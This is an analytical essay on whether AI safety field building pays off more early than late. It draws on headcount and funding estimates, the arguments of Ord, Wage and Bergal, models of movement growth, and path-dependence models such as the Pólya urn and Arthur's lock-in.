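# Returns to early versus later investment in building an AI safety research field

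## Field building and the question of when to invest

AI safety research is work on how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Technical researchers study what goes on inside AI models (interpretability), test models for dangerous abilities (evaluations), or look for ways to get useful work out of a model that may have aims its makers did not intend (control). The rest of the field deals with law, company policy and international agreements, and is usually called AI governance. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, includes both kinds of work in its definition, as long as the work reduces catastrophic risk.

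Field building, or capacity building, increases the people, skills, organisations and funding channels available to a field. Direct work is research, engineering or policy work aimed at the problem itself. A funder with a million dollars can pay a handful of researchers for a year, or pay for a training course whose graduates may do research for decades and draw in others. People who fund and staff AI safety have argued for more than a decade about when the course is the better use of money, and in particular about whether it achieves more while the field is young.

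### What field builders do

Much of field building is teaching. BlueDot Impact, a team of seven, runs introductory courses that have reached more than 7,000 people since 2021. Fellowships pay people to train for some months. MATS, which Stanford students started as a part-time project, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, while GovAI trains people for policy work and Tarbell trains journalists. University groups such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team run reading groups and retreats for undergraduates, and Kairos advises and funds such groups. Field building also includes conferences and workshops, such as The Curve and FAR.AI's alignment workshops, and shared research centres, such as Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London. The Center for AI Safety lists workshops, competitions and fellowships on its *Field Building Projects* page, and also runs a computing cluster for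 outside researchers. Grantmaking is part of field building too, because someone has to find and fund these projects.

Field building overlaps with direct work. A professor who spends most of the week on research may still train dozens of students, and 80,000 Hours also gives the example of SB-1047, a California AI bill that introduced many policymakers to the subject. A good early paper can make a topic respectable and so attract people recruiters would not have reached. The distinction therefore depends on the main purpose of the work, and some research spending also builds the field's capacity.

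### How large the field is

The most detailed headcounts come from Stephen McAleese, who counts full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, or the same amount of part-time work. He estimated that there were about 300 FTEs in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work in 2022. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. The 2022 total agrees with *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (January 2023), which gives around 400 people, three quarters of them in technical work, but with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. 80,000 Hours reports that the field had a few dozen full-time workers in 2017.

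McAleese listed organisations, then estimated the number of safety staff at each from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications. This method misses people who spend only part of their time on safety, or who work on it in a university department or company team that isn't labelled as a safety group. It also treats field builders inconsistently. The technical total includes MATS (20 FTEs), Constellation (18) and LISA with its related programmes (10), but the published tables do not list BlueDot or Kairos.

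The comparison between the two years is less reliable than either year's figure. McAleese's earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), had a category of about 80 independent and academic researchers that the later count lacks, and the later count covers more organisations. On the non-technical side, roughly 250 of the 490 or so FTEs in the 2025 table work at organisations that existed before 2022, though he had counted only 100 for that year. Some of those organisations grew, but a good part of the fivefold rise must come from counting more organisations. Another part comes from government bodies founded in 2023 or 2024. The European AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart make up about 135 FTEs across both tables.

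McAleese also estimated that technical FTEs have grown by 21% a year since 2010. This is probably too low, because he assumed that every organisation had its 2025 staff count in each year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the early totals and so lowers the growth rate. A commenter who was active in 2015 remembered at most 30 people when the curve showed about 50, and McAleese agreed that his estimate was too high. Another commenter noticed that McAleese's revisions always went upward and inferred that he might be undercounting the present by 50 to 100%, which would put technical FTEs in 2025 at 900 to 1,200.

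There seems to be no full published count for 2026. The closest covers only OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to search public profiles, and reported in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* that the four companies had 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai counted generously, including security staff, temporary fellows and even bug bounty hunters. It found 119 people at Anthropic, where McAleese had 40, and Anthropic still called the number too low. Looser estimates are higher. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is confident that thousands of people, but not tens of thousands, work on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue the wrong aims. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives a figure of "a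 few thousand" for the most important challenges from AI.

Training figures support the same conclusion. BlueDot's alumni include nearly 1,000 people in full-time AI safety roles, which is hard to reconcile with a field of 1,100 unless the field is larger or "role" is defined broadly. Kairos and Constellation expect fellowships to train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026, and only about 300 fellows for other kinds of work. Many of those 2,000 will not find or want a job in the field, but one year's expected trainees still outnumber everyone McAleese counted in 2025.

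### How much money there is

Funding has grown faster than headcount. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025 with a staff of 11, according to a March 2026 post in Multiplier by Asya Bergal, a grantmaker on the team. The team also covers other global catastrophes, but it now works mostly on AI. Coefficient Giving's total funding for technical AI safety, security and field building was $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects the total to exceed $1 billion in 2026 (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). In August 2026 it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. Kairos has received $50 million for two years, one of Coefficient Giving's largest commitments to AI safety field building.

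Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, from September 2026, describes an expected wave of giving, mainly through Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation. How much of this money a field can use well depends on its absorptive capacity, the amount of new money or people it can put to good use in a given period. A Coefficient Giving recruitment post from May 2026, *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, argues that the field is short of people to vet and create projects, and that having one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A commenter disagreed, naming five established organisations that could use an extra $10 million immediately. The reply was that additional funding for some of them might not meet the funder's standard, and that others were waiting for someone with time to evaluate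 them.

### Ord's list

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the first systematic statement of the timing question in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. His subject was labour aimed at reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, and AI was his main worked case. He named five effects that make an hour of work worth more at one time than at another:

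- Nearsightedness: the further off a problem lies, the less anyone knows about what will help, which favours waiting.
- Course setting: a change in the direction of later effort does more good the sooner it comes, because less effort goes the wrong way in the meantime.
- Self-improvement: skills, influence and better-run organisations, once acquired, keep paying off for as long as they last.
- Growth: early work can multiply the labour or money available later, through investment, fundraising or recruitment.
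- Serial depth: some research consists of steps that must follow one another, so extra workers at the end cannot make up for a late start.

Ord was least sure of serial depth. From the other considerations, he concluded that work should begin with recruiting, training and choosing directions, then move towards research on specific risks as they come closer. He thought it "quite plausible" that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that labour spent on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He gave these order-of-magnitude estimates without a model and asked others to build one. He also allowed for exceptions, because some early research is necessary to learn whether a risk is real, to win academic respect, or to give a movement something concrete to rally around. He counted all of these as reasons to do research for its effects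 on growth and direction.

### Three meanings of "early"

Ord wrote early in the development of AI safety, when the field was small compared with what it might become and there seemed to be plenty of time. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, and concluded that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years off.

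These senses of "early" used to coincide, but an investment can now be early in one and late in another. A student group that opens at a university in the autumn of 2026 with Kairos's help is late by the calendar, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest organisation in McAleese's tables, dates from 2000. It may still be early in the field's growth, because nearly everyone has yet to join if the field ends up with 20,000 people, although a large share have already joined if growth stops at 3,000. Whether it is early by the time remaining depends on how likely one thinks it is that AI will reach a given level by a given date. A first-year student who joins the group graduates around 2030. On the survey dates that Ord used, she would then have ten or twenty years to work before the even-odds date. If transformative AI arrives within the next few years, as Coefficient Giving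 considers possible, she may finish her degree after the decisive period has begun.

The three senses of "early" matter for different reasons. A newcomer's chance of shaping a field depends mostly on its stage of growth, meaning how many people and habits are already in place. The total work a recruit will do before the problem has to be solved depends on the time remaining. The calendar date matters mainly because it determines what people know and which outside events have already happened.

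Funders in 2026 still speak of acting early, but they mostly mean early relative to the time remaining. Coefficient Giving argues that money received now is worth more than the same money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. EA Funds (2026) makes a similar case for front-loading grants, arguing that organisations need small grants before they can absorb large ones. Both arguments concern the order of spending within a few years, and would hold in a field of any age that expected a deadline and a surge of money. They do not support the claim that a dollar in 2014 did more than a dollar does now.

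### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of early investment tend to conflate three claims: that it produces a larger field, that it influences the field's direction, and that late investment is still better than the other options available at that time.

A field's size and direction can change independently. A scholarship scheme that trains good generalists and lets them choose their topics may enlarge a field without changing its direction. If twenty existing researchers change subject because of a new research agenda, the field changes direction without gaining anyone.

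Field building can be worthwhile in 2026 even if it yielded more in 2014. A donor in 2026 cannot spend money in 2014, so the relevant comparison is with direct work in 2026. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one more dollar of field building produced 20 units of value in 2014 and produces 4 in 2026, while a dollar of direct work in 2026 produces 2. The marginal return on field building (the value added by one more dollar, given what is already being spent) has fallen by four fifths, but it is still twice the return on direct work. If direct work instead produced 6 units per dollar, it would be the better choice in 2026, even though the advantage of early field building over late would be unchanged. Similarly, founders may have had an influence over the field's direction that no later donor can match, but later donors may still do well to train people.

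In 2021 Bergal divided her time between technical grants and capacity-building grants, and came to think the capacity-building team had several times more impact, perhaps ten times more. By 2026 the technical opportunities looked much better to her and she saw a smaller gap between the two, but her Multiplier post still calls capacity building "massively underrated". She says she has no rigorous way to compare them, and she is judging her own team's work. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a technical research group, told her that Redwood and MATS represented two philosophies of how to get more safety research done, and that he found it very unclear which had done better.

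All three claims could be true even if the effect were bad. Ord warned that rapid growth could change a movement's core values or make it more likely to collapse. In a field that doubles every year, half the members joined within the past year. Bergal lists ways capacity building does harm, such as misrepresenting ideas to a wide audience or giving power to people who leave the field worse off. She counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX and once a major donor, among the substantial negatives, but thinks the good has outweighed the bad. 80,000 Hours reports that some critics object to the field as a whole, arguing that AI safety has sped up AI progress by advertising its economic potential, or has made political agreement harder by tying the subject to liberal politics. Anyone who accepts that criticism would treat proof that early funding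 had large and lasting effects as a reason to fault the funders.

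## How early recruits lead to more researchers later

### The multiplier argument

Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) illustrates the basic case for field building with two people. Someone can spend a little time on direct work, or spend the same time getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of their life. If recruiting the friend takes one year and each career lasts 40, the recruiter does 39 years of direct work and the friend does 40, for a total of 79 years instead of 40. Bergal puts the gain at "almost a factor of 2".

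The argument assumes that people can recruit others as capable as themselves, and that the direct work they give up is not much better than the work their recruits will do. Bergal supports the first assumption with surveys of what led people into their careers, and relies on her own and her colleagues' intuitions for the second.

With forty-year careers, a year of recruiting should add more research than a year of doing research if it has better than a 1 in 40 chance of producing an equally able colleague who would otherwise have worked on something else. A researcher ten times as productive as the likely recruit would need a 1 in 4 chance. But if the recruit would have joined two years later anyway, the year of recruiting gains only two years of work, and it has to succeed more than half the time. Recruiting can therefore be worthwhile despite long odds or mediocre recruits, but this is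 much less likely if it barely changes what people would have done anyway.

An older version of the argument, Matt Wage's 2012 post *The haste consideration* on the 80,000 Hours blog, makes a stronger claim. Wage wrote for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. He thought that most of them could persuade someone at least as effective as themselves to join in under two years. He compared a world in which you do nothing altruistic for two years and then devote the rest of your life to improving the world with one in which you spend those two years recruiting one such person and then stop. Your recruit does at least as much good as you would have done, so the second world is at least as good as the first. Two years now are therefore worth as much as all the years that follow. Wage advised readers choosing a career to consider carefully what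 they would be doing in the next few years, and to count years of study as a major drawback.

Many people objected that in the first world you might later recruit ten people yourself. Wage replied that your recruit is assumed to be at least as effective as you, and so would do something at least as good. The reply is valid, but the assumption is then very demanding, because the recruit has to match you at recruiting as well as at research, and would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. The advice also applies to the recruit, who should spend two years recruiting someone else, and so on. If everyone follows it, the movement grows but nobody does any direct work, and Wage gives no rule for when to stop recruiting.

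Neither argument depends on the field being young. The two years in Wage's argument come early in a person's career, so his reasoning applies as well in 2026 as in 2012, provided it still takes less than two years to persuade a recruit to join. Showing that field building is more valuable in a small field requires looking at how recruits bring in further recruits and how that process changes as the field nears capacity.

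### Three assumptions about growth

Suppose ten extra people join a field of 400, Stephen McAleese's estimate for 2022, and the field grows by 25% a year. That rate is between the 21% for technical work and the roughly 30% for non-technical work reported in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. How much the ten people add depends on why the field is growing.

Growth is endogenous if existing members cause it by teaching, hiring and writing. In that case, the ten newcomers bring in others at the same 25% annual rate as everyone else, and after ten years they account for 10 × 1.25^10, or about 93 people.

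If growth is exogenous, outside events cause it, such as the release of a striking product or a change in government policy. Later researchers would have joined even without the ten early recruits, so the ten add no one else to the field, and their number falls as people leave. If 5% leave each year, about six are left after ten years.

A field may also grow as its members bring in others but have a fixed ceiling, because only so many people will ever want to join or find a place. Ten newcomers make a field of 400 people 2.5% larger, and a field growing by 25% a year takes about 40 days to grow that much. The newcomers therefore put the field about 40 days ahead, but the difference in headcount shrinks toward zero as the field approaches its ceiling. The table assumes a ceiling of 4,000 and a logistic curve, an S-shape in which the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of places filled.

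| Cause of growth | Extra people after ten years | Extra years of work done in those ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing members, no ceiling | 93 | about 370 |
| Outside events, 5% leaving each year | 6 | about 78 |
| Existing members, ceiling of 4,000 | 27 | about 210 |

The effects of compounding take time to appear. After two years, the ten recruits have become 16 people if growth is endogenous, compared with nine if it is exogenous.

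If growth is endogenous and has no ceiling, a field's small size does not by itself raise the return to recruitment. Ten people who join a field growing by 25% a year become 93 after ten years, even if the field already has 4,000 members. The return depends on how many years of growth remain. The field's size matters when there is a ceiling. On a logistic curve, each recruit eventually adds K/(rN) years of work, where K is the ceiling, N the field's present size and r its growth rate when it was very small. Ten people who join when the field has 400 members add about 400 years of work in total, compared with about 54 if they join when it has 3,000. This is the clearest reason to expect more from recruitment in a young field, but it holds only if members cause the growth and the ceiling would have been the same without them.

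Toby Ord suggested in his Global Priorities Project essay that an hour of early movement building could very well produce a hundred hours of later labour. If a recruit and all the people who join as a result form a group that grows by 25% a year, the group will have done a hundred years of work after about 14 years. Ord expected such growth to level off once the most easily reached people had joined.

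Research on how scientific ideas spread gives some support to the logistic curve. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) describes models in which a research topic spreads like an infection. Scientists come into contact with people who publish on the topic, some of them take it up, and after a time they move on. For many settings of the model, the number of active researchers follows a logistic curve. When contact is very frequent or many potential recruits arrive from outside, the number grows in nearly a straight line, as it has in some real fields. If a field gains the same number of people every year whatever its size, recruitment isn't limited by how many members it has, so an extra member adds little beyond their own work.

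AI safety's growth probably comes both from existing members and from outside events. In McAleese's figures, growth in non-technical work speeds up around 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and some of the new staff worked at government institutes that field builders could not have created alone. If existing members cause only half of the 25% annual growth, ten recruits lead to 32 people after ten years, about a third as many as if they caused all of it.

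### Cotton-Barratt's model of movement growth

The ceiling calculation comes from *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015) by Owen Cotton-Barratt, who was also at the Global Priorities Project. He places every member of the public on two scales, awareness and inclination. Awareness is how much a person knows about a movement. Inclination is how favourably they see it, or would see it if they knew more. The movement consists of people who are high on both. As word spreads, people become more aware, and some grow friendlier or more hostile.

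He described four places where this can end. In saturation, the movement has enough people to do all the useful work. In acceptance, nearly everyone comes to agree with it. In controversy, nearly everyone knows about it but only a minority takes part. In collapse, people turn against it or lose interest. Under saturation and acceptance the final size is fixed, and recruiting only brings it closer:

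benefit = (eventual size − current size) × time gained

Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a movement of 10,000 people that gains ten a day and is heading for 100,000. Ten extra recruits put its growth one day ahead. That adds a day's work from 90,000 people, which is about 250 years of one person's work, or 25 years for each recruit. Each recruit would add only about 2.5 years if the movement stopped at 20,000 people, but 2,500 years if it reached ten million.

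Growth is better than direct work when a movement is far below its eventual size, its own members do most of the recruiting, and work done later is worth nearly as much as work done now. Direct work is better when the movement has done most of its growing, when it will never be large, or when the problem is urgent. Cotton-Barratt covered urgent problems in a separate report the same year. He also warned that if growth comes mainly from outside the movement, extra recruits could have a much smaller long-term effect.

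He made a further exception for existential risk. People who wanted to reduce poverty could already point to programmes that worked, but a shortage of credible research was holding back interest in existential risk. He thought direct work that showed a believable way to help was among the best ways to attract people to that field. The model therefore does not imply that the AI safety field of 2015 should have put recruitment ahead of research.

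The estimated value of an early recruit depends heavily on how large the movement eventually becomes. Cotton-Barratt supposed that effective altruism had 3,000 members and was gaining ten a day. An extra member would then bring its growth forward by a tenth of a day, which he cut to a fortieth because people go through many steps before they join. His guesses for the movement's eventual size ran from 50,000 people at the 10th percentile to 50 million at the 90th, with a mean equivalent to $10 billion of direct work a year. This made an extra member worth about $700,000, which he reduced to $300,000 after further adjustments. Most of that value comes from the largest scenario. The same calculation with his 10th-percentile size gives about $17,000 before those further adjustments.

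Cotton-Barratt wrote that the numbers were "basically pulled out of my head", but that he would be mildly surprised if they were wrong by much more than a factor of ten. An error that large would not have surprised one reader who had commented on drafts, and who doubted that the movement could get very large. That doubt looks better in hindsight, because a later post, *Why hasn't effective altruism grown since 2015?*, argues that growth stalled in the year the paper came out, and describes a long plateau at related blogs too. Another reader nonetheless thought the paper's line of thinking had shaped many community-building efforts, mostly for the better. Cotton-Barratt explained that he had wanted to give people a way to think about the value of one more member, since many were unsure how to count it even in principle.

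In a foreword added in November 2017, he wrote that he still agreed with the paper's points but no longer wanted to implicitly support global poverty as the main example. More importantly, he had left out the cost of communication and coordination, which rises as a movement grows. With this cost and diminishing returns (each unit of work adds less than the one before), doubling a movement's size might produce much less than double the value. People also differ in how much they can contribute to a given problem, so the ideal might be to include as many as possible of those best placed to help and few others. For some problems, that would mean quite a small community.

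The foreword gives reason to doubt the formula's assumption that every member adds the same amount. If a movement's output rose with the square root of its size, for example, the recruit in the example above would be worth about 12 years of what one more member adds today, instead of 25. Recruiting would still be clearly the better option for an average recruit, but a recruit with a tenth of the usual ability would be worth little more than one year.

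### Sempere and Trammell's model

Cotton-Barratt worked out the value of a recruit. *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (2021), by Nuño Sempere and the economist Philip Trammell, works out how a movement should divide its money and people between recruitment and direct work over time.

The model has two state variables, meaning quantities that carry over from one moment to the next: capital and labour. Capital earns a return, and the movement draws on it to pay for direct work and recruitment. Labour is the number of members. Some leave or die each year, and recruitment brings in others:

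yearly change in members = recruits − (loss rate × members)

The number of recruits depends on the money and members assigned to recruiting, with diminishing returns. Direct work also uses money and members, and its benefits diminish at a rate set by a parameter η. At η = 0 each unit of direct work does as much good as the last, and at η = 1 each doubling of direct work adds the same amount of good. The movement chooses the path with the greatest total benefit, discounted at a yearly rate δ. This rate includes any preference for earlier benefits, plus the annual risk that the movement loses its money, drifts from its values or is struck by an existential catastrophe.

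In an earlier version of the model, from September 2020, members could also earn money for the movement (earning to give). On the best path, one more earner must at every moment do as much good by funding direct work as one more direct worker would, and bring in as many recruits by funding recruitment as one more recruiter would. Otherwise, the movement would gain by moving someone to another job. These conditions imply that the ratio of spending per direct worker to spending per recruiter stays constant.

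One worked example in that version assumes a 6% return on capital, a discount rate of 0.5%, wages that rise by 3% a year, and recruitment that becomes 1% easier each year. It also assumes that doubling both the money and the labour put into recruitment yields only about 36% more recruits, and it sets η to 0.9. In the long run, membership grows by 2.96% a year, spending on recruitment by 5.96% and spending on direct work by 5.94%. Because recruitment spending grows slightly faster, it eventually takes up almost the whole budget. The number of direct workers keeps rising, but their share of the membership falls towards zero.

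Under the model's optimal plan, nearly all the money eventually goes to recruitment, but the shift is too slow to be strong support for field building. With a gap of 0.02 percentage points, the share of members in direct work takes about 3,500 years to halve. A simulation with the same values starts with $10 billion and 100,000 members, of whom 5% leave each year. Nearly everyone begins by earning money, and membership dips slightly before it grows. Over the first thousand years, the share of members in direct work rises to about 40%, while the share in recruitment levels off at about 0.65%.

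In the 2021 version, membership instead approaches a constant in the long run, and nearly all spending goes either to recruitment or to direct work, depending on where money is the better substitute for people. Sempere explained in the discussion that membership levels off because of the assumed recruitment function. If the number of recruits rises only with the logarithm of the number of recruiters, however much money they have, growth eventually stops, because departures rise in proportion to membership until they match arrivals. If recruits instead rise with the square root of labour times money, a rich enough movement can always buy more growth. He called the logarithmic kind of diminishing returns "brutal" and said it is an empirical question which kind applies.

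These long-run results hold only for a "patient" movement, one whose discount rate is below r − γη, where r is the return on capital and γ is the growth rate of labour productivity. With the values in the 2020 example, the threshold is 3.3% a year, so a 5% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is enough to put the discount rate above it. A commenter added that donors leave as well as workers and take their money with them, which reduces r and lowers the threshold further. Sempere and Trammell also leave out the possibility that the movement's own work reduces the risk of catastrophe, which is the purpose of AI safety research. They assume that all members are alike and that good direct work attracts no new members. For AI safety, the model is more useful for identifying what matters, above all the shape of returns to recruitment, than for deciding what share of a budget to spend on recruitment.

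The case for recruiting early is stronger if money cannot speed up recruitment later. *Movement building and investing to give later* illustrates this with a simple model of longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future. If many people can come to that view only gradually, through contact with those who already hold it, and money cannot replace that contact, a movement does better to spend money on recruiting now than to invest it for recruiting later.

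### What slows or reverses compounding

The growth calculations assume that recruits stay as long as other members do. If the annual departure rate for the ten people in the earlier example, and everyone they bring in, is ten percentage points higher than for the rest of the field, their numbers grow by 15% a year instead of 25%. After ten years, the group has 40 people instead of 93.

Some of those who leave may do harm. In the LessWrong discussion of Bergal's post, one worry was that training programmes supply people to capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. A member of the team at MATS, one such programme, replied that eight of its alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. Another participant raised a possible harm that this ratio doesn't cover, arguing that earlier field building had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic,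 and that counting them would probably make its total effect strongly negative. Someone replied that anyone who counts the companies should also count the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk, because without it the world would face the same dangers with less understanding.

The quality of recruits can fall too. A young field tends to attract people who were already interested, and later recruits need more persuasion or contribute less. Advances in AI may also make it harder for new recruits to contribute. One participant in the same discussion guessed that half of those who start in AI safety over the next year will never match the best AI systems at research. Others replied that newcomers use those systems themselves, and that much of the field's value comes from policy and communication. Another said that people, including some university students, often do useful work within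 a year of getting involved. If so, a recruit can still be worth recruiting, but someone whose research an AI system can replace will not go on to train others in it.

Training also depends on experienced people. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, wrote that researchers take a long time to train, that many drop out, and that trainees often need an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors. A field that grows by 25% a year has one newcomer for every four established members. In AI safety, about two fellows are expected to train in 2026 for every worker in McAleese's 2025 count. Even if the field is three times as large as he found, it has fewer than two established workers per fellow, and many of them do not mentor. Yet mentoring cannot be the only limit. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 post, reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and still leave places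 unfilled, which suggests that selectors doubt the next applicant on the list. The post's author thinks the fellowships are losing promising people.

Trained people then need jobs, and a field can train far more people than it has posts for. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* measures this with an "academic reproductive number", which compares the PhDs that professors produce with the faculty posts available. In most engineering disciplines it averaged between 5 and 10 from 2006 to 2021, giving graduates roughly a 10 to 20% chance of a tenure-track job. In biomedical engineering it was 12.1. Engineers have plenty of work outside universities, but an AI safety trainee who finds no job in the field may leave it.

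New organisations would help. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd argues that founders and field builders multiply the work of others, and that the field slows its own growth by giving them less status than researchers. Kidd, himself a founder and field builder, acknowledges a conflict of interest. Better training might also help. After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS Research recommended standard evaluations by mentors, placements in policy work and access to the kind of code that companies run.

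Fast growth can damage a field even when every recruit is good. Ord worried that it could change the field's values, cause the field to collapse, or dilute its valuable ideas with weaker ones. At 25% growth a year, about half of a field's members have joined within the past three years, so many newcomers learn its aims and standards from people who are fairly new themselves. Ord considered work that makes collapse less likely one of the most important kinds of self-improvement, and thought it worth doing early.

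Cotton-Barratt's paper works through an example in which a quick gain in members leaves a movement smaller later. The movement has 10,000 people, gains ten a day and is heading for a million. It has a chance to recruit 300 people at once through a controversial act that would put off 1% of everyone who might ever join. That is 100 people at the movement's current size, but 10,000 at its full size. If we count the work done up to twenty years after growth stops, the act loses more than twice as much work as it adds.

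The risk of collapse can matter just as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rapid recruitment would make a field 20% larger if it survived but would raise its chance of collapse from 10% to 30%. The field's expected size would then be 84% of what it would reach if it recruited slowly and survived, compared with 90% under slower recruitment.

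## How early members influence a field's direction

Ord's Global Priorities Project essay illustrates course setting with an imagined movement that was training specialists to fight one existential risk when it would have done better to train people with more general skills. An early switch saves more labour the longer the mistake would have lasted. Suppose a field grows by 25% a year, work in the wrong direction is worth nothing, and the field would otherwise notice its mistake after five years. Correcting the mistake at once saves about a quarter of the work done over ten years, because most of that work comes in the later years, when the field is larger. If the field would never have noticed, the same correction saves all of it.

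Setting a field's direction early is valuable mainly where fields tend to keep their first direction. A drawback, which Ord called nearsightedness, is that the people who set the direction first know least about what will turn out to be useful.

### How the first members pass on their choices

The founders of a field decide which questions belong to it, and they usually pick ones that suit their own training. Once they have defined terms, released a dataset or proposed a standard test, newcomers who work on the same questions can use these and compare results, while those who choose other questions have to build their own first. The founders' questions lose this advantage if someone answers them, they prove intractable, or companies and regulators start asking for something else.

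Founders also write the first courses, which later teachers often copy. Typing courses are central to the economic historian Paul David's account of how the QWERTY keyboard became standard. As Puffert explains in *Path Dependence*, typing schools and manuals taught eight-finger touch typing first on QWERTY machines. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because they could find typists trained on them, which gave new typists a reason to learn QWERTY. A syllabus can have the same effect if employers come to expect applicants to know its contents. But a reading list is much easier to change than a typist's habits, so this influence weakens quickly when teachers revise their courses every year or rival courses appear.

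The next cohort often trains by apprenticeship, taking over a mentor's tools, data and unfinished projects. Apprentices also absorb the mentor's unwritten sense of which results are interesting. A trainee who arrives with a doctorate in another subject, or who works under several mentors, is less likely to adopt any one mentor's taste.

In a field of twenty people, almost everyone competent to judge a paper or grant proposal has a stake in the outcome. Reviewers may reject a rival approach out of self-interest, or because they can't tell good work of an unfamiliar kind from bad. They have less control when there are several funders with separate reviewers, or when researchers routinely post papers online without prior review.

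People who hire favour candidates whose work resembles their own, because they find that work easiest to judge. Founders who later run organisations also decide which posts exist. They lose some of this power when universities, companies or governments begin hiring for the field by their own criteria.

Some of this influence can outlast the founders. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, pointed out that shared experience lets people form matching expectations and so coordinate without central direction. He also compared an organisation's codes and information channels to durable equipment. A research field's equivalents are its vocabulary, standard tests and shared idea of a good paper. New members have reason to adopt them because everyone else uses them, even if the people who chose them left long ago.

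### Two research agendas in an urn

The Pólya urn is a simple model of how early choices can have large effects. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. You repeatedly draw a ball at random, put it back, and add another of the same colour. If each ball represents a researcher and its colour represents their agenda, each draw represents a newcomer who meets one existing member at random and takes up that member's agenda.

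| Newcomers so far | Researchers | Chance that the next newcomer joins red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 red, 1 blue | 1/2 |
| Red | 2 red, 1 blue | 2/3 |
| Red, red | 3 red, 1 blue | 3/4 |
| Red, blue | 2 red, 2 blue | 1/2 |
| Red, red, red | 4 red, 1 blue | 4/5 |

The chance that the first three newcomers all join red is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4. If each chose by tossing a fair coin, the chance would be 1/8.

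In this model, red's expected share at any later date equals its share now. Suppose the first newcomer joined red. Red then has three of the four researchers if the second newcomer also joins red, and two if the second joins blue, so the second newcomer's choice changes red's expected long-run share by 25 percentage points. The 200th newcomer joins 201 existing researchers, so their choice changes the expected share by 1/202, or about half a percentage point. Anyone who arrives after both is as likely to copy the 200th newcomer as the second, but the 200th joins a much larger field.

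In the urn model, when there are two researchers on each side, a funder can raise red's expected share from 50% to 60% by adding one red researcher. With 101 on each side, the same change takes about 50 more red researchers. A late funder with about fifty times the budget can therefore steer the field as much as an early one could.

In this model, the two agendas' shares settle at some mixture, and at the start every mixture is equally likely. One agenda can drive out the other only if newcomers have a stronger reason to join the majority than they do here.

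### When one option drives out the others

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modelled people who arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. He assumed increasing returns to adoption, meaning that each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Half of the people naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B.

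In Puffert's version of Arthur's model, each person's preferred technology starts with a payoff of 10 and the other with 8, and every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff. People follow their own preferences at first. Once one technology is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even those who prefer the other do better with the leader, so everyone chooses it from then on. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* notes that Arthur proved one of the two must eventually lock in this way. With these payoffs it takes about 440 arrivals on average, so the outcome may stay open for a long time even in a field bound to lock in. Under diminishing returns, a lead makes a technology less attractive, and early differences tend to disappear.

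A second example, in which everyone has the same preferences, shows how an inferior option can win. Technology A has a payoff of 10 at the start and 19 after 90 adoptions, while B starts at 4 and would reach 31 after the same number. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after that, although all later arrivals would be better off if the early ones had chosen B. In the same way, a research agenda that yields publishable papers in its first year could beat a better one that needs ten years of shared tool-building.

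Besides increasing returns, this result requires that people look only at present payoffs and that nobody can own B and promote it at a loss until it catches on. David adds that switching must be costly, either because the parts of a system have to fit together or because people have invested in skills that are of little use elsewhere. Under these conditions, small incentives may not be enough to change the outcome. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, warned that standard policy measures cannot always shift market shares once they have locked in. In the urn model, by contrast, every extra researcher changes the expected result a little.

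Two economists, S. J. Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, objected that inferior lock-in is much rarer than this literature suggests. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, divided path dependence into three degrees:

- First-degree: an early choice persists, but the alternatives were no better.
- Second-degree: the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known that at the time.
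- Third-degree: people could have recognised and reached a better outcome, but did not.

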